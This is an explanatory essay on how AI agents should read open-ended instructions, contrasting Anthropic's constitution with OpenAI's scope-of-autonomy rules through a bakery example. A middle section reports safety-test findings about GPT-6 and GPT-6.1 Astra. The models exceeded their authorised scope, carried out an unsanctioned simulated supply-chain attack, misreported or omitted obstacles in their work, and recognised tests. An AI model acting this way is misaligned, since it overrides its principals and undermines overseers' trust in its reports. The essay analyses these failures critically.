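In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's *immediate desires*, *final goals* and *background desiderata*. Her immediate desires are what she wants from this request, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Her final goals are the reasons behind the request, and her background desiderata are the standards she would expect an answer to meet without mentioning them. If someone asks Claude to fix one bug, she probably wants working code, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but it shouldn't rewrite the program in another language. Anthropic also tells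 Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives and not to assume too much about what they "really" want.

When the baker says "grow my business", her immediate desire is more business. Her final goal might be an earlier retirement or a shop to leave to her son, and each would call for a different plan. Her unstated standards surely include honest dealing and probably include fresh dough. The constitution gives Claude a good list of what to find out, but no tradeoff rate between any two items. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid losing time by waiting, for example by making its choices clear and reversible, and to be most willing to pause just before a destructive act.

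OpenAI puts more weight on prior agreement. Since September 2025, its equivalent document, the Model Spec, has required an agreed *scope of autonomy* for highly autonomous work. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or contacting other people), and which resources it may use. It must also set a time or similar trigger at which the model stops until a person renews the scope. The model should confirm with the user before taking any step that can't be undone.

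Under these rules, a model should agree on a scope with the baker before it starts growing her business. The scope might include a better website and more wedding orders, €500 a month for advertising, no more than five extra hours of her time a week, and an end date in March. "Grow my business" would become a series of limited tasks, each of which she would have to renew. OpenAI also forbids scopes that encourage a model to gain money or other resources as an end in itself, so the model has to treat profit as something the baker wants for a reason.

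The two companies' rules overlap more than this contrast suggests. Anthropic also expects Claude to stay within what people have authorised, and OpenAI expects its models to consider goals that users haven't stated. The table shows one plausible reading of how each company's rules would apply to four decisions.

| Decision | Power of attorney with general authority | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
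|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price of rolls by 5% | Go ahead | Go ahead and tell her | Go ahead if the scope covers prices |
| Open on Sundays | Go ahead, unless the agent knows she would object | Ask, because it concerns her own life | Ask, unless she has agreed to the extra hours |
| Mortgage her house for a second shop | Allowed only if it fits her expectations or interests | Ask first | Ask first |
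| Give €5,000 to a charity | Forbidden without an express grant | Ask first | Ask, unless the scope allows gifts |

The developers' rules are stricter about Sundays than the law is. That makes sense, since a human manager probably knows the baker and can lose his job, while her AI agent may know little about her and can ask with almost no effort. But an agent that asks about everything uses up the time she hoped to save. Neither document specifies exactly how large a side effect must be to be worth mentioning.

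### A model that went on without asking

The Model Spec's rules on scope had been in place for a year when OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex tasks with little human help. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved the release planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe. Neither report gives failure rates, so it is hard to tell how unreliable the model was.

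The same model had improved at what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within scope as difficult. A baker, for example, would want an agent that tries a second mill when the first is out of flour, but not one that logs into her sister's account to borrow money for the flour.

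Two tests of whether the earlier GPT-6 Astra stays within its assigned scope gave opposite results when compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, when given a difficult or impossible task, the model went beyond its intended target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used simulated cybersecurity work. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

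In some of those runs, the model reasoned that an act was outside its scope but did it anyway because it judged the act harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Under agency law, an agent needs some reason to think the principal wanted the act, and the absence of a ban isn't one. Knowing more about the principal's values would hardly have helped, because the model had already identified the limit.

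OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes good results on them less reassuring.

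An agent that leaves out the obstacles makes its work look more finished than it is, so the baker may not realise she needs to stop it.

### Signs that a task has become a mandate

The legal and developer rules suggest several signs that a baker or her agent could look for while the work is under way.

| Sign | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| No result would finish the work, and no date ends it | Every scope of autonomy must expire |
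| The agent is choosing what to aim for, as well as how | The user agrees to the subgoals |
| Two sensible people would read the instruction differently and make different plans | The agent acts on a reasonable understanding |
| The next act affects something she hasn't mentioned, and people differ in how much they care about it | Unstated standards, and her right to run her own life |
| The next act gives something away, changes who benefits or passes on the agent's authority | Section 201 requires an express grant |
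| The next act would still bind her after she dismissed the agent | Revocation doesn't undo past acts |

These signs shouldn't count equally. The first appears in plenty of harmless work, including the standing flour order. The last two are good reasons to stop and ask even without the others. The middle three matter more when they occur together, since an agent that chooses its own aims is also more likely to affect things she never mentioned.

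Suppose the baker tells her agent to "answer customer complaints and put things right, up to €30 each". The work never ends, and "put things right" is vague, so it resembles an open-ended mandate. But the agent can do little except apologise, replace a cake or refund its price, and a wrong refund costs her at most €30. It needs a rough idea of how generous she is, which it could get from twenty old complaints. With 400 complaints a year, it could still spend €12,000, so she should also set a yearly limit. Within these limits the work is close to a bounded task, but it would become a mandate if the agent began changing the opening hours because most complaints were about long queues.

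In the second case, she tells the agent to sell her second shop by June for the best price it can get. The task looks bounded at first because it has a deadline, a test of completion and a clear aim. One buyer offers €100,000. Another offers €115,000 if she promises not to open another bakery in the town for five years. An agent that checked only the deadline and the price would accept the second offer, but the promise would bind her long after the agent had finished and affect something she never mentioned. Only she can say whether she might want to open another bakery there during that time. The agent needs to ask whether she would give up that option for the extra €15,000. It doesn't need to learn what she hopes to do with the rest of her life, and once she has answered, it can go back to selling the shop.
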